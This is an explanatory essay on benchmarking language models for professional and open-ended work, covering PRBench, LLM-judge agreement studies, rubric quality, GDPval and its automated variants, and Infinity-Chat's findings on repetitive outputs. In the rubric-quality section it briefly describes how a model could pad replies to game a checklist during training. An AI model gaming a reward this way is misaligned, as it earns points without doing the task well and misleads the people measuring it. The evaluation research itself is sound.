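PRBench uses o4-mini as its judge because it was cheap. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good result for the judge but less reassuring about the criteria. Most readers were supposed to mark each criterion the same way, and a kappa of 0.59 means that two professionals still disagreed fairly often.

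OpenAI made both the judge, o4-mini, and the highest-scoring models. Because the researchers pooled the grades for GPT-5 and Claude, the kappa can't show whether o4-mini graded GPT-5 slightly more leniently.

### Scores in November 2025

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models. The best scores on the full set were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law. On the harder half of the tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had the best scores, which reached 0.39 for finance and 0.37 for law. The researchers had picked those tasks because the same 20 models did badly on them, so the scores were bound to be lower. Newer models did consistently better, and later ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 would probably score higher.

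A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a model's replies were acceptable, and it is hard to say what score would be good enough. PRBench compares models only with one another, so we don't know what a competent lawyer would score for a reply written in the same chat window. A lawyer might well omit several of the 17 points on purpose.

Models with similar overall scores could differ widely on specific topics. On criteria about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 only 0.16. Web search raised o3's score on the hard law tasks from 0.35 to 0.40, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the hard finance tasks from 0.27 to 0.21. According to the researchers, some models relied too heavily on search results instead of giving a coherent answer.

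Longer replies did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B wrote nearly twice as much as the top-scoring models but scored lower.

### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Agreement between a judge and an expert is less informative than it seems when both use the same rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested how much judges agree without a shared rubric. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade two models' responses to 100 writing tasks. When each judge first recalled relevant knowledge and wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between the judges' scores was about 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five assigned headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity).

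Song and colleagues conclude that shared structure accounts for about 62 percent of the agreement, since (0.62 − 0.24) / 0.62 is roughly 0.62. Giving the judges a complete shared rubric barely increased agreement on one model's responses and slightly lowered it on the other's. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the paper also reports higher correlations (0.43 and 0.53) for what appears to be the same method of writing separate rubrics.

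The researchers call much of the usual agreement between judges an illusion. In their best example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both reviews praised its professional presentation and missed that a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When the judges had to recall relevant facts before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch only 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

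A less alarming explanation for the low correlation is that judges with different rubrics are measuring different things. Two teachers would also disagree if one marked for argument and the other for style, and a shared rubric is meant to prevent that. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which scores were right. It does show that PRBench's kappa of 0.60 is evidence only that o4-mini applies the criteria much as an expert would, not that the criteria are the right ones. But expert criteria can fix the problem with the pitch, because a professional who knew about the ban could write a criterion that mentions it.

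### Cheap judges and official answers

A cheap judge may be good enough if the rubric contains the expertise. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions and graded all the answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2 percent. The more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

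Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. He measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges.

| What the judges saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria made no measurable difference when the judges had the official answer. Without the criteria or the official answer, the judges also scored more generously, by 7.4 percent of full marks. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but not on questions where they needed the official answer.

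PRBench still needs its criteria because it has no separate official answers. The criteria often contain the facts an official answer would supply, such as the formula for the liquidity ratio. Lin's results suggest that o4-mini was a sensible choice for criteria of that kind.

The results are less encouraging for open-ended writing. The essays all received nearly the same marks, within 4 percent of full marks, however much guidance the judges had. The six sets of essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human marked the answers, so Lin could not determine which.

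### Criteria that judges dispute

Choosing a judge matters more when a criterion is open to interpretation. For *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected human-written or human-checked criteria from benchmarks such as InFoBench and AdvancedIF, along with real model responses. Four judges assessed each response, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reassessed the rest. If they agreed this time, the case went into an Easy set of 2,034 cases. Otherwise, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the arguments, and the cases on which these two agreed became a Hard set of 1,452.

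GPT-4o was right on 84.4 percent of the Easy set but 56.0 percent of the Hard set, where guessing would get 50. On the Hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0, and o3 84.8, though o3 had helped decide the correct answers. People who checked a sample of 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85 percent of them, so the small difference between the top two scores means little. Accuracy in ordinary use should be higher than these figures, because even the Easy set contains only cases that the judges initially disputed.

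Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 gave an explanation before its verdict, it was right 82.2 percent of the time with separate criteria and 70.4 percent with the whole checklist at once. In another test, three judges scored the same model's responses on an existing benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55 to 80 percent when they marked the whole checklist without explanations. With separate criteria and explanations, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank to 12 points.

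Pan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Lin's, but the criteria were very different. An official answer settles most disputes about an exam question, but there is no official answer on whether a reply stays in character, which was one of the hardest things for judges to assess. PRBench's criteria probably fall somewhere in between. Its judge marks each criterion separately, which should help, but a criterion about practical advice leaves more room for opinion than one about a formula.

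### Ten pros and ten cons

Even a good judge will grade poorly with a bad rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine common faults, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. Some faults make grading inconsistent, such as vague language, bundling several requirements together, or requiring "correct" totals for 30 invoices without giving the totals. Others make the rubric measure the wrong thing. It may omit a requirement, count the same one twice, accept only one narrow method, or test for a different goal from the task's, such as academic citations in a haiku.

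Criteria can also be easy to game. One example gives five points for listing at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, with no check that any of them are relevant. A model could get full marks by padding its reply. This matters more when developers use the rubric for training, because the model then has thousands of chances to learn that padding earns points.

The ninth fault is poor weighting. Aich and colleagues describe a rubric for a decision memo that gives five points for the correct filename and only one for the right decision. To find out how common this is, they examined 60 rubrics written by experts for two other benchmarks. They had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five specialists and vote on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate a correlation, heavier weights tended to go to the less essential criteria. The panel could be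 wrong too, since one language model played all five roles.

In PRBench's final validity check, a reviewer who approves criteria one by one can spot an incorrect statement of law, but may not notice that an important point is missing or has too little weight. The professional who edited each task had a better chance of noticing those problems.

Even with sensible weights, a total score can hide how a model does in each category. In the diagram study by Zhou and Shbita, a change to the prompt improved a small model's logic but lowered its combined score, which gave logic no more weight than syntax, completeness or error handling. The same happened with a second small model, from IBM, whose logic score rose from 58.90 to 73.90. Someone who cares mainly about logic should keep the change, and could look for another way to fix what got worse. PRBench's category scores also let readers see such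 trade-offs. A law firm might reasonably prefer a model with better legal accuracy to one that earns more points for extra insights.

### When good replies take different routes

Suppose a small company asks how to get money from a customer who won't pay. One good lawyer might suggest a payment plan because the customer is worth keeping. Another might recommend going to court at once, before the customer runs out of money. If the rubric gives points for both approaches, a reply that mentions both will score highest, even if it never recommends a course of action.

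PRBench requires its criteria to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which makes most sense when there is only one. Open-ended requests can have many good responses, and this is the central difficulty in grading them with checklists. Criteria such as "at least two of the following" allow some choice, and penalties discourage some irrelevant material. But in general, adding another correct point can raise a PRBench score and can't lower it, so leaving one out rarely helps.

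*TutorCaseBench* avoids this by requiring a reply to meet only one criterion. Its criteria come from published case studies of students who refused to work, withdrew or became upset. A language model extracted the approaches that had helped each kind of student and turned them into criteria, averaging 2.9 criteria for the tutor's next reply and 2.5 for a long-term plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall success rate, 55.8 percent. It succeeded on 67.0 percent of immediate replies and 43.3 percent of long-term plans.

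Those figures probably understate how often the replies were acceptable, because a sound approach that doesn't appear in the case study counts as a failure. The rule reduces the advantage of covering everything but doesn't remove it, because a reply with three approaches has three chances of matching a criterion, even though it gains nothing more after the first match. University students, not teachers, checked the rubrics, and they checked whether the criteria matched the source papers, not whether the advice was good.

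*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,620 consultations from a Chinese online hospital, all with images that patients had uploaded. Each case stops just before a doctor's reply that required clinical judgment, and the model being tested has to write the next message. To create the rubric for each case, a language model writes a draft based on the case and the doctor's actual reply. Physicians point out problems and the drafting model revises the rubric until the physicians have no more changes. They revise or remove criteria that fit only the original reply, so that a different but clinically acceptable reply can also do well.

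The rubrics also limit the length of responses, because the hospital restricts how long a doctor's message can be. These limits counter the incentive to mention everything, and a PRBench rubric could likewise limit the length of a response to a client who needs a quick answer.

Unlike PRBench, MedRealMM includes a professional's score for comparison. None of the 19 models matched the doctors overall. Some met at least as many positive criteria as the doctors, but they also triggered more negative ones, such as those for unsafe or unsupported advice. The comparison may favour the doctors, because a rubric that starts from a doctor's reply is unlikely to list that doctor's choices as faults. Even so, a patient has good reason to care more about one dangerous recommendation than about several helpful extras.

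Some questions have many good answers, of which a reply needs only a few. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses these in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what dish is in the picture and how to make it. Rubric writers first describe how the facts fit together, for example as a list in which every item is required, a list from which any few are enough, or a series of steps in order. Fixed rules then turn this description into simple checks for an LLM judge.

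Suppose a question asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, and the rubric lists seven. The main check is whether the reply names at least two of them. Each of the seven also has its own check, but these count for less. If the question had no other checks, a reply with two dishes would get about three quarters of the full score, and a reply with all seven would get the full score. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score. The benchmark is still difficult, and the top score is 58.7 percent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

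GAMUT's method suits lists of facts better than competing strategies, because a reply can name seven dishes without contradicting itself but can't sensibly recommend both suing a customer and keeping the relationship friendly. A rubric for the unpaid bill would work better if it treated the two strategies as alternatives and penalised mistakes that would be serious under either. A grader following a rubric still can't give credit for a good strategy that nobody listed, whereas a professional who compares two complete pieces of work, as in GDPval, can recognise one.

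## GDPval: professional work compared side by side

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations compare models' work side by side with that of human experts, instead of marking it against a rubric. The researchers work at OpenAI, which announced the benchmark in September 2025.

Most GDPval tasks require files rather than chat replies. One public task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, comes from the work of a touring band's sound technician. The model has to draw a one-page stage plot that venues can use to set up before the band arrives. The plot needs icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers. The speakers must be numbered anticlockwise, and the lists of inputs and outputs must be side by side at the top. Judging whether a stage crew could work from the drawing takes experience, although anyone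 can check the numbering.

### From the US economy to 1,320 tasks

To choose their tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors, including finance, manufacturing and government, that each contributed more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, though the final set has 44 occupations rather than 45. Because they ranked occupations by total wages within a sector, not by individual pay, the set includes concierges as well as accountants.

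To decide which occupations were mainly digital, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their frequency, importance and relevance. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. The researchers divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three to get a weight for the task. Then

digital share = (total weight of digital tasks) / (total weight of all tasks).

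An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its total task weight. Suppose a property manager writes reports (weight 0.9), answers emails (0.6) and inspects buildings (0.8). The digital share is 1.5/2.3, or 65 percent, so the occupation qualifies. GDPval would test the reports and emails but not the inspections, because every task has to be computer work.

Professionals wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10 percent of applicants were accepted. For each task, the expert supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a finished piece of work. The expert also matched the request to O*NET's list of tasks for the occupation. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times,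 and at least three. One reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the material provided.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. The published tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific occupational tasks. The paper gives their average length as about seven hours in one place and 9.5 hours in another. The median is lower, at five hours, because a few very long tasks raise the average.

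Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, list GDPval among the benchmarks that make the "mistake" of choosing fields by share of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12 percent when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the benchmark in *GDPx* in early November.

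That seems a reasonable way to track the strongest models. It is less useful for estimating how AI might affect office work in general, and it relies on the researchers' forecast of where AI will matter. GDPval relies less on forecasts, but it uses GDP only to choose occupations, not to weight them. The public set gives every occupation five tasks, regardless of how many people it employs.

Five tasks are also too few to assess a model in one occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much useful work models do per unit of energy, ran the open model GLM 5.2 on the public tasks. In the one legal occupation, the model matched or beat the human expert on 60 percent of tasks, with an interval from 20 to 100 percent.

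### When two experts disagree

Experts in the relevant occupation graded the public tasks by reading the request and its files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

The researchers score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, is

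agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two experts who pick opposite winners get 0, and they get half credit when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement between two experts averaged 71 percent by this measure. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent agreement between experts. Measured from a baseline of 50 percent, the grader scored 16 points and the experts 21, a larger relative gap than the 5 percent the paper describes. Agreement was also lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers connect with models tending to favour their own responses. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example because it had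 no internet access.

A simple calculation shows how disagreement affects scores. Leave out ties, and suppose that each comparison has a correct verdict, which each expert independently reaches with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. If a model's work is truly better on a share p of the tasks, experts will prefer it on

observed share = 0.82 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p).

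A model whose work is better in half of the comparisons will still score 50 percent, but one whose work is better in 40 percent will score nearly 44. Grading errors therefore shrink a ten-point difference to between six and seven points, and a five-point difference to about three. Using more graders makes the scores more precise but doesn't undo the shrinkage.

For a model scoring near 50 percent, the margin of error from chance is between about 2 points (if all 1,980 verdicts were independent) and nearly 7 (if the nine verdicts on each task were always the same). A three-point lead on GDPval is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, though comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Such a lead is probably even weaker evidence among the best models, because experts agreed most about the weakest ones.

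An automated grader could still agree with an individual expert more often than the 71 percent rate at which experts agree with each other. In this simple model, a grader that always gave the correct verdict would reach 82 percent. The calculation also treats all disagreement as error, but two good accountants may want different things from a report. In that case there is no correct verdict, and a score near 50 percent could mean that the profession is divided.

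### The first results

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better. In the next sentence, they write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks". The discrepancy may be a slip or reflect a different way of counting, but only the 47.6 percent figure has a stated definition.

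Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 because it didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files or didn't use the data they had been given. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

Some of GPT-5's formatting problems were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers added a general prompt telling it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt also reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86 to 64 percent and raised the win rate by five points. Experts are right to consider formatting because it matters to clients, but an overall preference doesn't show how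 much of a model's lead comes from better slides and how much from better analysis.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they most often judged it usable but weaker than the human's. In about 29 percent of the ratings, they judged it bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. In another 23 percent, they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's, which fits how much experts disagree with each other.

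The researchers also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, reviewing the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time.

An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent. If an expert reviews each GPT-5 attempt and redoes the task when the attempt loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as an expert, but with review and rework the process is only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5 percent, it would be slower than having the expert do the task without a model. The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that the expert discards every losing attempt, since many were usable, but it also leaves out the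 harm from any catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### GDPval-AA: no human graders

The best-known current scores come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which language models replace human experts as judges. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1, in which models attempt the 220 public tasks with a code environment, web access and up to 250 turns. For each comparison, one of three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) sees the task, its files and two anonymous submissions, and picks the better submission. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video.

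The submissions come from two different models, not from a model and a human expert. A variant of Arena's Bradley-Terry method, which also allows for differences in the judges' reliability, turns the verdicts into ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. These were the leading models in late November 2026, leaving out repeat entries for the same model at lower settings, with Arena's leader added for comparison:

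| Position | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 ± 26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full | 1857 ± 25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 ± 23 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 ± 24 |
| 14 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 ± 24 |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 overlaps with those of the next five entries, so these scores don't establish which model is best. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking in the same month, so the qualities that win votes in chat seem to differ from those that win here.

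Nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models, which might reflect some self-preference because one of the three judges is also a Claude model. But Meta's Muse and Moonshot's Kimi rank second and third without a judge from their own companies, and OpenAI has a judge on the panel but no models in the top 15.

The ratings also don't show how models compare with professionals. In June 2026, version 2 replaced a single judge with a panel of three and set the scale so that human experts' work scored about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source. Version 2.1 dropped that reference point. Even if experts would still score near 1000, a model's lead of several hundred points would reflect the preferences of LLM judges rather than professionals.

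### Checking LLM judges on the same tasks

In October 2026, Zeinali and colleagues ran a small check of such judges. Their main judge, an inexpensive model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each piece of work with a human expert's. It also received a rubric, which the expert judges in the original study did not. The researchers then gave the same GLM 5.2 submissions, four per task, to two other inexpensive judges.

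| Judges compared | Same verdict: win, tie or loss | Same verdict when ties count as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 72.3% | 72.8% |

Human experts also reviewed 32 randomly chosen comparisons without seeing Gemini's verdicts, and agreed with it on 23 (71.9 percent). This figure isn't directly comparable to the 71 percent agreement between experts in the original study, because Zeinali and colleagues counted ties as wins, while Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit for a tie. With only 32 comparisons, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so Gemini could be as good a judge as a second expert or clearly worse. The check covers only Gemini, so it doesn't validate the other two judges or the stronger panel that Artificial Analysis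 uses.

In the same study, Gemini judged two separate attempts by GLM 5.2 at each of the 220 tasks and reached the same verdict on 171 of them, or 77.7 percent. The changes in verdict must come partly from real differences between the attempts and partly from the judge's inconsistency, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, results based on a single attempt per task, as in GDPval-AA, depend a good deal on chance.

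Zeinali and colleagues also had a second group of experts do the tasks with help from Claude, which took them about 23 percent less time on average under the study's weighting. GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts working alone. Different people produced the two sets, so AI assistance may not explain the whole difference. But the result means that any claim of parity with professionals depends on which professionals the model is compared with, and many now use AI. Patwardhan and colleagues had partly anticipated this, suggesting that stronger models could replace the human baseline as scores rise.

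### Recognisable style, cost and missing context

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but this did not fully hide which model had done the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The researchers left style and content alone because editing them would have changed the work being tested. An expert who preferred one model could therefore have recognised its work. Any resulting bias probably didn't favour OpenAI much, since a competitor's model won. LLM judges have the same problem, because anonymous submissions keep their style.

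Human grading is also expensive. The paper's figures for review time and cost imply wages of about $47 an hour. At one hour per comparison, grading a single model would cost over $90,000, compared with about $20 on Arena-Hard. The researchers offered the automated grader as a cheaper option, but said it was not a full substitute for experts and still recommended human comparison.

A more basic limit is that GDPval's prompts specify exactly what the model should do. Experts who graded the tasks rated 89 percent of them well specified. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, which file is current and whether the assignment makes sense. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on conversations, confidential personal data, specialised company software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

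To measure the effect, the researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. RealSWE found a similar drop for short coding requests. The GDPval experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main results. It also tested only GPT-5, and newer models may do better. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and said they were working on more tasks and on versions with more interaction and realistic context.

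Other organisations have since tried to make the tasks more realistic. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in version 5.0, although it still publishes the scores. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark Artificial Analysis built itself, which has 91 tasks from four business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails and spreadsheets. The model has to find the information it needs and can't ask anyone questions. It does each task separately, without access to its work on earlier ones.

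Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, which tests models on tasks lasting several hours in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, using real office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5 percent, plus or minus 4.7 points, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5, at 73.5 percent, is again within the margin of error.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) leaves the most unstated. Its 50 tax cases contain 1,789 files, with incomplete instructions and contradictory records. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A model correctly replied that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. But it didn't warn her that she would lose this exclusion if the sale was delayed past August 2027. A fully specified prompt would probably have included a question about the deadline, which the model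 might have answered correctly.

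## Infinity-Chat: measuring the range of answers a model gives

GDPval's experts compare one finished piece of work with another, which doesn't show what else the model might have written. If a model gives fifty bakeries the same good slogan, graders may approve it every time, and the score won't show that the slogans are identical.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of repetition by asking many models the same questions repeatedly. The questions came from Infinity-Chat, a dataset they extracted from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations.

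### From chat logs to 26,070 open-ended queries

The researchers started with 37,426 single messages to GPT-4, all in English, non-toxic and 15 to 200 characters long. GPT-4o filtered out greetings, nonsense and questions about the model itself, reworded unclear messages, and classified each remaining one by whether it had a single suitable answer or many. This left 26,070 open-ended queries, such as "Write a May the 4th joke", and 8,817 closed ones, such as a question about how many atoms are in 6.71 grams of sulfur. The closed group includes some writing tasks. One is to write an email thanking Kathy for her fast reply and confirming that her invoice has arrived, which leaves little to decide except the wording.

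To check the sorting, three people judged each of 100 queries, and a majority called 89 of them open-ended. In about 35 percent of the individual judgments, people thought a query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19 percent they thought it had fewer than three.

Jiang and colleagues also built a taxonomy of open-ended queries, with six main categories and 17 subcategories. They drafted it by hand from about 100 queries, and GPT-4o then labelled the rest. These are some of the larger groups:

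| Type of query | Share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| Writing in a particular genre | 38.5% |
| Explaining a concept | 23.6% |
| Learning a skill | 23.5% |
| Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% |
| Hypothetical scenarios | 22.2% |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% |
| Recommendations | 11.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a query can have several labels. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 74.7 percent of the time, so the shares are approximate. The length limit excludes queries in which users explained their situation in detail.

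### Fifty replies from every model

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues chose 100 queries and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They turned every reply into an embedding and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. Identical replies score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. Fifty replies make 1,225 pairs, and the average over those pairs measures how much a model repeats itself.

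For the 25 models the paper discusses in detail, the average similarity was above 0.8 on 79 percent of queries. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, for example, averaged 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

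For each query, the researchers also pooled the 1,250 replies from the 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. Someone who asks several chatbots to get a wider range of ideas may therefore gain less than they expect.

### How similar would different ideas be?

As a point of reference for these figures, Jiang and colleagues report that replies to unrelated queries have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. But any two replies to the same query share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of replies that answer the same query with different ideas. For example, if the query asks for a metaphor involving time, one reply might compare time to a river and another to a thief.

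Using the original replies from 43 of the models, they found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the replies by idea, and 0.72 when clustering software did. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The size of the gap between these results is uncertain, partly because the 61 percent seems to describe averages for whole queries, not individual pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say the unrelated replies are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

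The two groups also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original replies and found a river in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The original description was wrong, but one dominant metaphor hardly suggests more variety than two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

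The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected replies from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. The most effective versions, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

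Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear how much of the repetition is specific to models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people given the same prompt might also repeat the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and didn't use them.

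### Twenty-five opinions of the same reply

If a query has many good answers, people will prefer different ones. To study this, Jiang and colleagues took 15 replies to each of 50 queries and had 25 people rate every reply from 1 to 5. They also collected 12,500 judgments in which people compared pairs of replies. Preference datasets often have only about three judgments per item, which is too few to tell real disagreement from one unusual judgment.

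An average can hide such a division. Suppose 25 people rate two jokes for a birthday card. Everyone gives the first joke a 3. The second gets twelve 5s, twelve 1s and one 3. Both average 3, so a reward model trained on averages learns to score them equally, even though about half the raters love the second joke and the rest mostly can't stand it. Anyone buying the card for a friend would want to know whether the friend would like that joke.

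Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement mainly by entropy, which Raju and colleagues had used to find prompts that didn't fit a single category. Here it is calculated from the share of people who gave each of the five ratings, using base-2 logarithms. The first joke has an entropy of 0 and the second 1.20, out of a possible 2.32. Entropy ignores the distance between ratings, so twelve 5s, twelve 4s and one 3 would also give 1.20, even though those readers nearly agree.

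The researchers then compared automatic scores with the average human rating. Over all 750 replies, the correlation was 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for LLM judges. On the 60 replies where people disagreed most, as measured by entropy, it was 0.18 for reward models and 0.28 for judges, and on the top 30 it was close to zero for both. This suggests that automatic graders do worse where people disagree, but the result depends on the measure of disagreement. When disagreement was measured by comparing the majority with the minority, the reward models' correlation on the top 30 was 0.38, higher than on the full set. A correlation from 30 replies also has a margin of error of about 0.35.

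Jiang and colleagues report a similar drop for replies of similar quality. To find these, they removed any reply whose average rating fell outside the range

Q₁ − k × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. The strictest setting, k = 0.5, left 598 replies. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell from 0.43 to 0.28, and the best reward model's fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

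Most of that drop may be a statistical effect of removing the best and worst replies, which lowers almost any correlation because only the harder distinctions remain. If the average ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 80 percent would alone reduce a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.30 and one of 0.46 to about 0.33. The same effect probably contributes to the results on disputed replies, since replies that divide people tend to have middling average ratings. The graders may therefore be no worse at comparing similarly rated replies than their overall performance implies, although a correlation of 0.43 is already weak.

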